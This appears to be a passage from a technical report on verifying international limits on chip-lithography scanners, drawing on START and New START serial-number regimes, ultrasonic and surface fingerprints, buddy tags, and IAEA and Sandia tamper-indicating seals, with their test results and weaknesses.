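Fuller finds it plausible that one or both governments thought the two tags too complicated or too intrusive, and that political convenience in Washington decided the outcome. These are informed guesses, since he says he did not know the government's final strategy. He represented his department on the working group that had to approve any tag, but an informal circle of officials called the "Ungroup" had set up that group. The State Department's official history also mentions the Ungroup. Other agencies were protecting interests that the scientists often could not see. Fuller also came from Pacific Northwest, whose ultrasonic tag was a finalist, and that may incline him to blame politics rather than the tags.

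The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in the Soviet Union sets out a proposal for the Soviet side. Permanent monitors would watch every plant that made first-stage motors for multiple-warhead missiles that had a mobile version. For single-warhead missiles, they would watch the final assembly plants. Under this approach, the United States was "prepared to drop its proposal for unique identifiers, or tags", which would make the treaty much simpler to conclude.

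The telegram supports complexity and convenience as explanations. Intrusiveness is harder to judge, because a government that accepts foreign monitors at its factory gates has already accepted considerable intrusion, though it might still object to their attaching tags to its missiles. The telegram is also a negotiating text, so its drafters had good reason to present a concession attractively and keep their other motives to themselves. Still, it establishes that the United States offered to withdraw the tags, though not that the Soviet Union had refused them.

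The offer must have come before the treaty was signed in July 1991, but Fuller dates the working group's acceptance of the two finalists to 1991–92. The diplomats may therefore have given up the tags before the technical review was over. Fetter and Garwin had foreseen this kind of trouble and advised working out the whole verification system before spending much on hardware, and adding tags to a treaty only if the parties could not agree without them.

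### What made the host's numbers tolerable

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes how mobile missiles were tracked under START from factory to destruction. Monitors were stationed permanently outside the final assembly plants, and under Annex 6 the host told them each new missile's number before the missile left. The number went into a shared database. The host announced a move between sites at least 24 hours ahead and confirmed the arrival within 48 hours. Inspectors could visit a base at short notice to check that the missiles there were the ones on the list, including after an exercise, when the host might have tried to bring back extra missiles with the legal ones. The host had to destroy each missile by an agreed procedure. An official analysis of START on the Federation of American Scientists' site also lists a binding letter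 on checking that used canisters held no missiles.

In this arrangement, a forged number gained the host little. If it built an extra missile at a monitored plant and gave it the number of a legal one, the monitors would still have seen an extra missile leave. A duplicate number was useful only for a missile that had never passed the gate, because the host had built it before monitoring began or in a secret plant. The United States was unsure how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before START, and the Congressional Research Service accepts that the system would not have stopped a determined effort to build and hide some.

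The gates were expensive and intrusive, so the two sides limited their number. *National Security Directive 40*, a May 1990 presidential directive since published by the State Department, restricted the US offer to about four monitored plants in each country. Other plants able to make the first-stage motors would face short-notice inspections, and the remaining solid-fuel rocket plants would receive scheduled tours.

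### Wider use of the numbers in New START

New START, which came into force in 2011, extended the serial numbers to all the long-range missiles and heavy bombers it covered. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that each country could choose the size of its numbers and how to apply them, as long as inspectors could read the numbers from where their escort had them stand. The United States planned to use its bombers' existing tail numbers.

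A missile in a silo or submarine is out of sight, so the host had to display a copy of its number on or near the launcher. In the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on the Replication of Unique Identifiers* (2013), the two sides agreed that a sign on a stand or cone beside the hatch counted as "directly on" a submarine's launch tube. If the host put up a temporary shelter over the hatch so that inspectors could view the warhead section, the number also had to be visible inside the shelter.

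Inspectors use the number on a cone to find the database entry the host assigns to that hatch, so that they can look for contradictions in the host's records. A card on the door of a scanner's bay would serve the same purpose. Neither can identify the missile or the scanner itself.

New START also ended permanent monitoring at the factories. Instead, the host gave 48 hours' notice before a new missile left, and the other side's satellites could watch for it. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics objected that Russia supplied the list of numbers and nobody could confirm that each was unique. The treaty's defenders replied that the United States had 15 years of records from START, and that Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, whereas the Soviet Union had built dozens a year. Any missiles hidden before START would by then be old and probably badly maintained.

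The treaty did let inspectors attach their own devices in one case. The United States kept some bombers in storage at an air base in Arizona, with their panels and openings sealed against dust and heat. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* provides for Russian inspectors to examine these bombers and then put unique seals on their weapons bays. On later visits, the inspectors would only check from the outside that the seals were intact. The United States therefore agreed to let foreign inspectors seal its own strategic weapons, although nobody was flying or servicing these aircraft. Sealing a scanner in storage would be a close parallel, but sealing one in use would be much harder.

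New START expired on 5 February 2026. Roos writes on History.com that this left the United States and Russia without a formal nuclear agreement for the first time in decades.

### Whether a scanner has a factory gate

For an imported scanner, the supplier's sales records can partly replace START's monitors, because they provide a count that the host did not make.

An agreement could also station monitors at the gate of a domestic toolmaker's factory. A missile's first stage is a single large object, so a gate sensor can be set to stop anything big enough to contain one. A scanner, however, can leave in many crates and be reassembled at the chip plant. The factory also ships spare parts, so a crated lens could be a legitimate replacement or part of an undeclared machine. A prototype that runs in the hall where its builders assembled it never passes through the gate.

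Monitors might do better at the factories that make the most difficult components. The US proposal to watch the plants that made first-stage motors rested on a similar idea, since a missile cannot fly without one. For a scanner, the obvious choice is the projection optics, which are hard to make and likely come from few factories. This is an inference from how the machines work, and nobody appears to have tried it. Monitoring optics factories would also miss a scanner built with optics from an older machine, unless the inspectorate had already recorded that machine and tracked its parts.

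Limits on chipmaking tools would also leave less room for error than START did. Fetter and Garwin noted the general view that a hidden stock of missiles matters militarily only if it is a sizeable fraction of the legal one. A country with hundreds of missiles would gain little from two or three more, so some uncertainty was acceptable under START. But if an agreement allows a country ten scanners, one extra machine adds a tenth to its capacity.

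New START's defenders could also point to a long record and slow production. An agreement on chipmaking tools would start without such a record, perhaps while the host was expanding production of its own machines. The United States faced a similar situation with the Soviet Union in the 1980s, when it wanted monitors at the factory gates before it would settle for serial numbers. Without such monitors, the inspectorate would have to count the tools itself inside the chip plants, and it would need its own tags to maintain that count between visits.

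## Ultrasonic and surface fingerprints, and tags kept beside the item

A host that worries about contamination may refuse to let inspectors glue anything to its scanners. The inspectors could then identify each machine from its own material, or give the host a token to keep beside it. An ultrasonic reading of the metal in the frame looks the most promising way to identify a particular scanner, although the published tests are small. A token can help inspectors count scanners without touching them, but it cannot show which scanner is which. If the host is willing to declare how many scanners each plant has, a dated list serves much the same purpose as the tokens.

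### How ultrasound recognises a piece of metal

Most metals consist of tiny crystals, or grains, that form at random as the metal solidifies. In cast iron, flakes of graphite lie among them. No two spots have the same arrangement, and a foundry cannot produce a chosen one. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory began work in 1989 on a tag that uses this randomness. The tag became one of the two finalists in the START programme.

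The operator holds a reader against the surface. A probe inside the reader sends a short pulse of high-frequency sound (about 20 megahertz for metals) through a bag of fluid and a layer of gel into the part. The surface returns a strong echo, then the grains below scatter the sound and return weaker ones. The reader keeps only the echoes that arrive within a set time window, which correspond to a set depth. The probe then moves a fraction of a millimetre and repeats the measurement until it has covered a small square.

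The sound beam is wider than a grain, so each point in the resulting image combines echoes from many grains rather than showing individual ones. The echoes strengthen or cancel one another depending on exactly where the grains lie.

To compare a new image with the reference reading, a computer first subtracts each image's average brightness and divides by its standard deviation, so that a stronger signal overall makes no difference. It then lines the images up and measures how far they differ. If *a* and *b* are the adjusted brightness values at the same point in the two images, and there are *N* points, the usual measure is

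*D* = Σ(*a* − *b*)² / 2*N*

This score equals one minus the correlation between the images. Identical images score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament* (Good, Simpkins and colleagues, 2003) counted any score below 0.6 as a match.

Getting a good score depends on reading the same grains in the same way. Good and colleagues built an aluminium fixture to return the reader to within half a millimetre of its earlier position. The gel has to fill the gap between reader and surface, because air blocks the sound. Temperature changes the speed of sound, so the same time window corresponds to a slightly different depth. Mechanical stress also alters how grains scatter sound, so a part's reading may change once engineers remove its load.

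### The tests on dummy bombs

In September 2002 the team took a portable reader to Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles US nuclear weapons. They tried it on six training models of the B61 bomb, none of which contained explosives or nuclear material. The fixture pressed against the bomb's lifting lugs, and it did not fit one model because of an irregularity in the surface. The operator took two reference readings of each of the other five.

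Someone then covered the label on one model, and the operator had to identify it from new readings. The models had not moved, so the operator knew roughly where this one stood in the row. The next day, Pantex staff ran a stricter test in which they chose a model themselves, covered its label and moved it out of sight of the others.

| | First test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with the same model | 4 | 2 |
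| Their scores | 0.562 to 0.697 | 0.313 and 0.469 |
| Comparisons with other models | 16 | 8 |
| Their scores | 0.790 to 1.023 | 0.969 to 1.071 |

The operator named the right model both times, but in the first test two of the four genuine comparisons scored above the 0.6 threshold and failed. Good and colleagues note that both would have passed with a threshold of 0.75. But they chose that figure after seeing the scores, and it is only 0.04 below the 0.790 scored by a different model.

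Genuine matches normally score about 0.1, and Good and colleagues could not explain why these scores were so much higher. They wanted to investigate the effect of the fixture. In the first test, the two new readings agreed well with each other, at 0.192, but badly with the references from earlier that day. This suggests that the fixture may have caused the high scores by sitting differently on the lugs in the two sessions.

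During the same visit, the team read a training model of the W56 warhead, using its holding frame to position the reader. After they removed and replaced the reader, the scores were 0.008 and 0.034. These are excellent, but the team had only one W56, so they could not check whether a second one would produce a different image. They also read an aluminium test plate five times over nine months after its reference reading, and the worst score was 0.320. This is good evidence that the instrument is stable, but not that a reading of a working machine would still match a year later.

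None of these tests included a forgery. The method can read even metal just over 2 millimetres thick, so a host could cut a plate from a tagged frame and set it into another scanner's frame, and the plate might carry the whole fingerprint. Inspectors would have to look for a joint around the reading spot, perhaps by using ultrasound to check that the metal is continuous through the frame's full depth.

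### Reading a scanner's frame

A scanner's frame should suit this method better than a bomb in some ways, because a chip plant keeps its temperature steady and the frame stays in one place. Pacific Northwest has also made the reader much easier to use. Good, Tanner and colleagues (2016), in *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Unique Item Identification*, replaced the moving probe with a phased array, a row of small ultrasonic elements that a computer controls. This cut the time for a reading by 98 per cent, to under a second, and the reader's weight by 80 per cent, which matters because the old reader was hard to hold still. The team used the new reader to sort five stainless steel samples correctly, which is again a very small test.

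The host would still have to accept some gel on the machine, though the inspector would wipe it off afterwards. The gel in the Pantex tests was half water. Good and colleagues think many other fluids would work, so the host could choose one its cleanroom already permits. The fixture would need edges or holes on the frame to press against, and these would have to stay unchanged through servicing.

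Cast metal and steel are the safest materials for ultrasonic fingerprints. Granite, which forms the base of some machines, also contains randomly arranged crystals, but these are often much larger than metal grains, and small cracks between them can weaken the sound. Pacific Northwest lists alloys, ceramics and composites as suitable materials but does not mention stone. An inspectorate would therefore need to test granite before relying on it, probably at a lower frequency.

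Like an attached tag, a fingerprint identifies only the part that carries it. Inspectors could read several parts, provided each has an accessible surface.

A host might be more willing to allow ultrasonic readings if its own engineers had first taken a reader apart. There is a precedent for giving the other side the equipment. In 1998 Pacific Northwest delivered a reader to a Russian institute in Obninsk so that the institute's staff could assess it for monitoring nuclear material.

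### Casting the surface in plastic

Argonne National Laboratory, another of the START developers, chose to identify an item by the microscopic shape of its surface. Palm and De Volpi describe the method in *Plastic-Casting Intrinsic-Surface Unique Identifier* (1995). The inspector picks an area about a centimetre square and can roughen it with sandpaper to make it harder to copy. The inspector then dips a strip of cellulose-acetate tape in acetone and presses it onto the area. The acetone dissolves some of the plastic and carries it into the scratches. When the acetone evaporates, the plastic hardens, and the inspector peels off the strip, which now carries a copy of the surface. The inspector throws away the first casting because it picks up loose debris.

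A laboratory coats the next casting with a thin layer of gold and examines it in an electron microscope at about 5,000 times magnification. An ordinary microscope can't magnify that much, and even at lower powers it keeps far less of a rough surface in focus.

Palm and De Volpi also tried to copy a surface. They made a plastic casting of it, deposited gold on the casting and dissolved the plastic, which left a gold foil with the original's shape. The copy was good enough to pass a simple comparison. Two castings of the original had a correlation of 0.919, and the original and a copy had 0.875. The copy differed mainly along the sharpest ridges, which appear brightest in the microscope, so they added a second measure that takes the brightest 15 per cent of points in each image and counts where they disagree. This measure showed the difference much more clearly, with a score of 0.547 for the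 castings and 0.900 for the copy.

They proposed accepting an image if its correlation was above 0.7 and its disagreement score below 0.6. One copied image in seven still passed, even though they had chosen the limits using those same images. But each image covers a spot only about 4 micrometres across, so the laboratory can check many. If it required 80 per cent of 144 spots to pass, a copy of that quality would have almost no chance of passing. They had yet to test this rule. The gold foil was too fragile for anyone to take a casting from it, so it could not have fooled an inspector in the field.

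This method does not suit a scanner in use. Sanding releases particles, and the acetone could cause trouble in a cleanroom. Palm and De Volpi list corrosion and weathering as weaknesses and recommend a cover, usually a barcode label, which would again require the adhesive the host objected to. The inspector also has to leave the plant before knowing whether the machine passed.

Fuller found that some surface tags were not durable enough, including Argonne's castings and two optical methods from Pacific Northwest, one using holograms and the other a video microscope. Even in a cleanroom, cleaning, handling and tools can change a surface. Fuller concluded that the most secure approaches were features buried in the material or spread through the whole item, and active electronic devices. The first category favours ultrasound, his own laboratory's method.

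A camera that could read the metal's texture on the spot would avoid the acetone and the wait, but inspectors would have to place it in almost the same position each time. For random patterns in general, the National Research Council suggested dividing the image into cells larger than the likely alignment error and recording only which cell each feature falls in. This makes small misalignments matter less but leaves fewer details for a counterfeiter to reproduce.

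A laser could also mark the surface without adding material. *Basic Research of Intrinsic Tamper Indication Markings and Patterns* (2016), a Sandia project, compared such marks with maps recorded when the marks were made. Most of its experiments used flat surfaces. Laser marking would probably be easiest at the factory, so it would suit new machines better than scanners already installed.

Surface and ultrasonic fingerprints rely on the same principle as the physical unclonable functions proposed for AI chips, but an inspector can read them with external equipment, even a home-built scanner.

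### A token for each permitted machine

Sandia's buddy tag is a battery-powered box that the host keeps near an item but does not attach to it. Despite its name, it does not identify the item, and any buddy tag can accompany any machine. It is more like a permit that the host must produce on demand.

*Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem* (Jordan, 1991) describes a tag designed for missiles that is kept beside the missile rather than attached to it. Attached tags would have let inspectors recognise a missile each time they saw it, and so learn how it moved around the country and perhaps how often it needed repair. A chipmaker might object to attached tags for similar reasons, since its machines' repair records are commercially valuable.

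Sandia and Princeton University revived the idea for nuclear warheads. *Buddy Tag CONOPS and Requirements* (Brotz, DeLand and colleagues, 2015) describes how it would work. The inspecting country supplies one tag for each weapon the treaty allows. The host distributes the tags so that each site has at least one for every weapon there, and sends a tag with any weapon it moves to another site. If the treaty limit falls, the host returns the surplus tags.

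The inspecting country can then announce a short-notice inspection of one site. From that moment, the host may not move any weapons or tags until the inspection ends. The inspectors check that each tag is genuine, that nobody has tampered with it and that it has not moved since the announcement. They then count the weapons and search other spaces large enough to hide one. If there are more weapons than valid tags, the host has broken the limit.

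The tags can all sit in one storeroom. For lithography scanners, inspectors could then check the tags in an office and count the machines through a cleanroom window, if they could see every bay.

### Detecting a tag that has moved

The hardest technical problem is detecting a slow, careful movement without raising an alarm when a lorry passes. Jordan's prototype had three accelerometers at right angles. A computer integrated each signal twice to convert acceleration into displacement, and kept only frequencies between about 0.01 and 1 hertz. This removed the steady pull of gravity, slow sensor drift and most rapid vibration. Tapping the box had little effect, but a slight attempt to move it set off the alarm.

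Jordan reported that the device could detect an acceleration of ten millionths of gravity. A tag accelerating that slowly from rest would take more than two minutes to travel a metre. To test for false alarms, Jordan recorded a 27-tonne lorry crossing a speed bump just over a metre from the device, and a locomotive passing less than 4 metres away at 72 kilometres an hour. After filtering, both signals were clearly distinguishable from the tiny movement the device was meant to detect.

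DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, built a newer version with a commercial motion sensor and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A red light means the tag has moved. A yellow light means it has stayed still but has not yet run for the required time, such as 24 or 48 hours. A green light means it has stayed still for the full time. They proposed a reflective particle tag to prove that the box is genuine, and a sealed metal case to reveal tampering.

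The design had to report any movement of more than a metre and ignore any under 75 centimetres, distances that DeLand and colleagues call arbitrary. One reviewer suggested using a satellite-positioning receiver instead, which costs under $20 and is accurate to a few metres. That would be accurate enough to show that a tag had not come from another site kilometres away, but the signal may not reach inside a chip plant.

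DeLand and colleagues had not yet measured the tag's error rate, and they left a full attempt to defeat it for later. The sensor cost several thousand dollars and the case about the same, which is a serious expense for thousands of warheads but a small one for ten scanners. They chose a sensor free of US export controls, and a later article, *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals*, also describes a motion detector built with accelerometers free of export controls. Using such parts would help if the host is a country to which their makers could not export controlled ones.

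### Ten tags and eleven scanners

Suppose an agreement allows ten scanners, five at each of two plants, and the inspectorate issues ten buddy tags. The host secretly installs an eleventh scanner at the second plant. Inspectors who visit the first plant find five scanners and five tags, so nothing looks wrong. If they visit the second plant instead, they find six scanners but only five tags, which proves a violation without a visit to the first.

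The host could send a tag from the first plant to the second in advance, but the first plant would then have five scanners and four tags. No matter how the host divides the ten tags, at least one plant has fewer tags than scanners. If inspectors choose a plant at random each time, they have at least a 50 per cent chance of finding the shortage on one visit and a 94 per cent chance within four. If the scanners were spread over ten plants and only one was short of tags, inspectors would need 22 visits for a 90 per cent chance of finding it.

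The host's best chance to cheat is to move a tag after it learns which plant the inspectors have chosen. A tag that is always on would record the journey. But DeLand and colleagues adopted a reviewer's suggestion that the host switch the tags on only when an inspection is announced, which saves power and avoids recording movements between inspections. The host then has to switch the tags on before it could bring in another tag.

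Suppose the two plants are an hour apart by road. If the host has 20 minutes to switch on its tags, a tag from the first plant will arrive too late. If it has two hours, a driver can deliver the missing tag, and the inspectors will find six scanners and six tags that appear not to have moved. The deadline must therefore be shorter than the fastest journey between any two plants, including by helicopter. Plants a few minutes apart should count as one site.

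The host could also try to remove the extra scanner before the inspectors arrive. This is a serious problem with warheads, which are small, so DeLand and colleagues expect that most work at a site might have to stop and that someone would have to watch its exits. A large scanner would be much harder to dismantle and remove in a day or two, so inspectors could probably let wafers and staff come and go while watching for large crates. A small electron-beam system would be easier to remove, and the host could hide either machine behind a locked door.

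### What a matching count can conceal

The numbers can also match when one of the scanners is a fake. Reviewers of the buddy tag repeatedly objected that a host could display a dummy warhead and hide the real one elsewhere. DeLand and colleagues suggest seals or random measurements as a remedy. Inspectors could also ask the host to print a test wafer on the scanner, which would be impossible with an empty shell.

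An old but working scanner would pass that test, so the host could still substitute one for its best machine without changing the count. Issuing different tags for different classes of scanner would limit this, but would not reveal a swap within a class. To detect that, inspectors would need to identify individual machines, for example with ultrasound.

DeLand and colleagues also consider whether buddy tags offer anything beyond a simple declaration. They argue that the tags link what inspectors see at one site to the national total, and that they do so even if the host never says how many weapons each site holds. The second advantage seems stronger. In the example, the host could instead file a list showing five scanners at each plant, and the inspectorate could forbid changes once it announces an inspection. Six scanners at the second plant would then contradict the list, just as they would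 outnumber the tags. A host that will declare the number of scanners at each plant therefore gives inspectors most of the benefit without tags. Buddy tags would be worth the trouble mainly if the host wants to keep those numbers secret.

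## IAEA loop seals and electronic seals

A tag or an ultrasonic fingerprint identifies only the part that carries it, so a host could replace most of a scanner and leave the tag in place. A loop seal can reveal such a replacement. The inspector threads a wire or optical fibre through two or more parts and locks its ends inside a small body. Nobody can then separate the parts without opening the loop or breaking something it runs through. The IAEA has used metal loop seals on nuclear material and equipment since the 1960s.

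An electronic seal is probably best for scanners, because engineers have to open them for servicing and the seal records the time of every opening. But no loop seal can show what someone did to the scanner while the loop was open.

### What an intact loop proves

Returning inspectors need to know that nobody has opened the loop and that the seal is the one they left. The IAEA's equipment handbook, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), adds that the enclosure around the sealed item must be checked too. Inspectors have to examine the enclosure, the wire and the seal, because someone could get into a cabinet through a loose back panel without disturbing the seal.

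Most IAEA seals close containers, but the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* (2014) describes a use closer to sealing a scanner. A metal seal on a bolt shows that the item the bolt holds in place, such as equipment, a door or a crane, has not moved since the inspectors' last visit.

### The metal cap and its trip to Vienna

For decades, the IAEA's standard seal was the metal cap, a copper and brass device about the size of a coin. Before a seal leaves headquarters, staff give it a number, make random scratches and solder smears on the inside of the cap, and photograph the marks. At the plant, the inspector passes a stranded wire through the item and the base of the seal, then snaps the cap on. The cap encloses the wire's ends and the marks, so the host cannot see the pattern it would have to copy.

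On a later visit the inspector examines the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire and takes it back to Vienna with the seal. Staff there compare the inside of the cap with the original photographs. If the item still needs a seal, the inspector fits a new one before leaving.

The metal cap is cheap, simple and quick to attach, but checking it is slow. In 2011 the IAEA was planning to automate the check. A laser would read the fine texture of the metal, and a probe would find breaks in the wire using eddy currents, which are small electric currents that a magnetic field sets up in metal.

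On a scanner, the delay in checking a removed seal would be a bigger problem than the labour. Suppose an inspector replaces the seal on scanner 3 and flies home, and a week later headquarters finds that the old seal was a fake. The inspectorate then has strong evidence of tampering, but the inspector didn't examine the machine more closely before leaving, and the new seal may be protecting a substitute lens.

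### A seal that inspectors can check on site

In 2020 the IAEA used *Safeguarding the Future* to ask outside companies and inventors for ideas for a seal that inspectors could authenticate without breaking it, and for materials that would make tampering more obvious. The IAEA described the basic task as closing a container and finding out three years later whether anyone had opened it.

The agency also published about 40 detailed requirements, which Sandia's engineers used as a guide when designing their own seal. Smartt, Corbin and colleagues (2023), in *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, quote the requirement that the body must hold the wire against a steady load of at least 30 kilograms. White, Parada and colleagues (2024), in a paper of the same title, add that the body should survive a fall of 1.2 metres, a person stepping on it, and up to three years at temperatures between −50 and 150 °C. A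 seal in a chip plant would need little of this toughness, except perhaps to withstand a dropped tool or someone stepping on it.

IAEA staff developed the replacement, the field verifiable passive seal. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* how they had to balance cost, security and ease of use while keeping the seal acceptable for joint use. Joint use would matter for a chip agreement if two rival governments had to rely on the same seal.

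The new seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, a tough plastic, and has unique patterns etched into its surfaces. It has no battery, and inspectors can fit it without tools. Wagman (2022), in *Small device, big effect*, describes the reader as a case with a special lens, a light and the IAEA's own software. After fitting a seal, the inspector enters its location and takes three reference photographs, which go to headquarters. On the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the pictures on the spot. When the IAEA demonstrated the seal at its 2022 General Conference, it said the reader also records who attached and checked each seal, and when.

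In both accounts, an IAEA officer says that the reader makes tampering "immediately obvious". Neither account gives an error rate or describes attempts to defeat the seal, so the claim is hard to assess. An inspectorate may have good reason to keep the results of such attempts secret, but a country deciding whether to rely on the seal would want to see them.

The main benefit for a scanner is that an inspector who finds a bad seal can act before leaving the plant, for instance by taking an ultrasonic reading of the parts behind it. The host would have to allow a camera close to the machine, and may accept this more readily if it can screen off everything except the seal.

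The IAEA planned to expand use of the seal from 2023. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, describes the seal as still gradually replacing the metal cap.

### Fibre loops and a record of every opening

Inspectors could already check some seals on site, including the COBRA seal, which uses a bundle of plastic optical fibres instead of wire. When the inspector closes the seal's body, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random. Light shone through the bundle then produces a pattern of bright and dark points. The inspector photographs this pattern and compares it with a new photograph on each visit. The pattern doesn't exist until the seal closes, so nobody can prepare a copy beforehand. In the COBRA V version, the plastic body also contains reflective particles, which appear in the same photograph.

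Hymel (2014), in *Material Sealing and Monitoring*, writes that COBRA seals cost more than wire seals, take longer to install and are sensitive to radiation, though radiation would not matter in a chip plant. The IAEA reported in 2016 that it usually fitted COBRA seals with metal caps to improve reliability. A host would then have to defeat two quite different devices.

An electronic seal monitors the loop continuously. The IAEA's electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) sends a pulse of laser light through the fibre about eight times a second. If a pulse does not return, the seal records an opening, and later records when the loop closed again. The fibre's light-carrying channel is only about 9 micrometres wide, and the IAEA knew of no way to splice such a fibre between two pulses.

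The seal also has to protect its own record. Switches detect anyone opening the housing, and a foil of fine wires lining the inside detects drilling. If either detects an attack, the seal erases the secret keys it uses to authenticate and encrypt its data. The host could still destroy the seal but should not be able to produce a false record that passes as genuine. The main batteries last two years. An emergency battery lasts about ten years and keeps enough power in reserve to erase the keys.

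On a scanner, inspectors could compare this record with the host's maintenance schedule. Suppose the host declares that engineers will open the joint between lens and frame on 4 May from nine until three, and the seal records that opening and another of 40 minutes on 20 June. The host would have to explain the second opening. But if the host had changed the lens during the first, the record of that opening would still match the declaration. The IAEA can link its electronic seals to cameras, which would help detect such a change, though a chipmaker might well refuse to let a foreign camera film the inside of its scanner.

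Because the seal keeps a record, the plant's own staff can also open and close the loop, as the IAEA allows at nuclear plants, so an inspector doesn't have to attend every repair.

A newer electronic seal, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, has begun to replace EOSS. By mid-2025 the IAEA had installed it at eight facilities in four countries and had finished designing a wireless version. The agency also reported that its electronic seals, cameras and other unattended instruments worked more than 99.9 per cent of the time they were used. This is good evidence that such equipment rarely breaks down, but the figure does not measure how well the seals resist attack because it counts only system failures.

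### How many seals the IAEA uses

Published seal counts differ because some cover seals inspectors checked during a year and others cover seals in place at one time. Some also include only one type of seal. The latest dated totals are for 2021, and an undated IAEA page gives the number installed.

| Date | Number | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About 20,000 | Metal caps used in a year | IAEA |
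| 2014 | About 1,000 | COBRA seals in place | IAEA |
| 2016 | About 16,000 | Metal caps distributed and checked in a year | IAEA |
| 2016 | About 2,000 | COBRA seals fitted in a year | IAEA |
| 2020 | Over 15,000 | Metal caps distributed and checked in a year | IAEA |
| 2021 | Over 17,000 | Passive seals checked during the year | Wagman |
| 2021 | 27,900 | Seals checked during the year | IAEA |
| Undated | More than 23,000 | Seals installed at nuclear facilities | IAEA |

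The two figures for 2021 probably differ because the larger one includes electronic seals, although the IAEA does not explain the gap.

Chipmaking tools would need far fewer seals than nuclear safeguards do. If a country had 200 scanners and inspectors put five seals on each, they would check 1,000 per round, about a seventeenth of the passive seals the IAEA checked in 2021. An inspectorate on that scale could afford expensive electronic seals and laboratory checks on a sample of the passive ones.

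### Sandia's colour-changing puck

Sandia's Puck is a disc 30 millimetres across and 15 millimetres high that turns black when someone damages it. According to Smartt's *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* (2025), Sandia developed it while the IAEA was working on its own new seal.

The clear plastic shell holds chopped beads of several colours, made from the absorbent material used in nappies. The beads have soaked up a solution of L-DOPA, a chemical that forms a dark pigment when it is exposed to oxygen. If someone drills into the shell, air enters and the beads permanently turn black. The coloured beads settle differently in every Puck, so their arrangement also identifies it.

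To fit the seal, the inspector pushes a wire through soft plugs in the shell. Small teeth inside let the wire slide one way and grip it if anyone pulls it back, like a cable tie. A hard enough pull collapses a plastic cone beneath the teeth and lets in air. White and colleagues found that removing the wire turned the Pucks black. They do not report whether the wire held against the 30-kilogram load in the IAEA's requirements, or whether a reader could match photographs of the beads.

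Of the 83 Pucks made for testing, one darkened without tampering when it left the air-free chamber where it was assembled, and another four darkened after someone inserted the wire. About 6 per cent of the seals therefore failed before they had been used. An inspector could discard the failed seals and fit others.

The remaining Pucks survived drops of 3 metres and a crushing force of 350 pounds (159 kilograms). After up to four days at −30, 30 or 40 °C, they looked unchanged and still turned black when White and colleagues drilled into them. At 55 and 70 °C they darkened noticeably, though less than after tampering. Ultraviolet light and strong radiation had a similar effect.

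The Pucks' worst fault is that they also darken at room temperature, over two to four months. White and colleagues made another 85 Pucks in 17 versions to find the cause. Every version with plugs aged significantly, and after three or four months some Pucks were dark enough for an inspector to suspect tampering. Only the versions with solid lids stayed fresh, but a wire can't be threaded through those. White and colleagues think the plugs dry out, become porous and slowly let in air, and they were looking for a better rubber.

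White's 2024 slides on the Puck describe an ageing study of 70 seals in 14 versions, about 20 of which gave a false alarm after 128 days. At that rate, if 200 scanners carried five seals each, inspectors would find that about 286 of the 1,000 had turned black within a few months. This is only a rough guide, because the study included versions that Sandia would never use, but the Puck is unsuitable for yearly inspections until the plugs improve. White suggests that ageing might help to identify each seal, because the change would be difficult to counterfeit. But ageing would also make each seal look less like its reference photograph, which seems a bigger problem.

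Sandia and Oak Ridge National Laboratory have also designed a larger version with a chip that an inspector can read from a distance to identify the seal and check that the wire is unbroken. They intended it for stores of spent nuclear fuel, where radiation makes it risky to approach every container. In a chip plant, it might let an inspector check a seal without touching the scanner.

### Why inspectors still use seals that testers can defeat

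Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) reported in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* that their team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had defeated every seal design it examined. The tests predate the IAEA's field verifiable seal by two decades, but they are a good reason to have independent testers attack any new seal, as the START laboratories did with their tags.

Johnston and colleagues found that small changes to a seal, or to how people use it, could often make it far more effective, though users almost never made those changes. They also called for better training. Buying a more expensive seal is a less reliable remedy, because price was a poor guide to effectiveness in their tests. For a scanner, this suggests putting at least as much effort into the inspectors as into the hardware. Inspectors should know what traces an attack on their particular seal would leave, and they need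 enough time at each machine to look for them.

The IAEA has an independent body look for weaknesses in every sealing system it authorises. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010) describes assessing a seal while it is still being developed, as the IAEA's suppliers did with an adhesive seal. Assessing a seal during development costs more and delays its introduction, but designers can still fix weaknesses before it goes into production.

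An article from the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, criticized the IAEA for adopting the metal cap seal and another seal from American domestic use with only minor changes. Staff at the US laboratories replied that they had modified the seals before the agency adopted them. A domestic seal mainly has to reveal tampering by a thief or a dishonest employee, while a treaty seal has to withstand a government that owns the building and can spend months on an attack. A seal for scanners should meet the treaty standard from the start.

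Time also helps the host. White and colleagues point out that an adversary can plan an attack for as long as a seal stays in place, and can exploit any weakness it finds for as long as the design stays in service. They recommend replacing individual seals regularly, and Smartt's final report recommends changing the designs as well. Inspectors replace metal cap seals whenever they check them, but a seal that they can check in place may stay there for years, so the random removals that Tolk suggested for particle tags would be useful here too.

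Other devices can compensate for some of a seal's weaknesses. If inspectors took an ultrasonic reading of the lens mount on scanner 3 before sealing it, a second reading would reveal that the host had changed the lens, even if the host had repaired the seal perfectly.

### What a loop needs from the machine

A loop has to pass through two parts, so each needs a hole or a lug. The wire also has to have too little slack for anyone to separate the parts. If the machine has no suitable holes, the toolmaker is unlikely to want an inspector to drill them. Adhesive seals need no holes, but the IAEA uses them for 24 hours at most. They could cover a joint overnight during an inspection, but not between annual visits.

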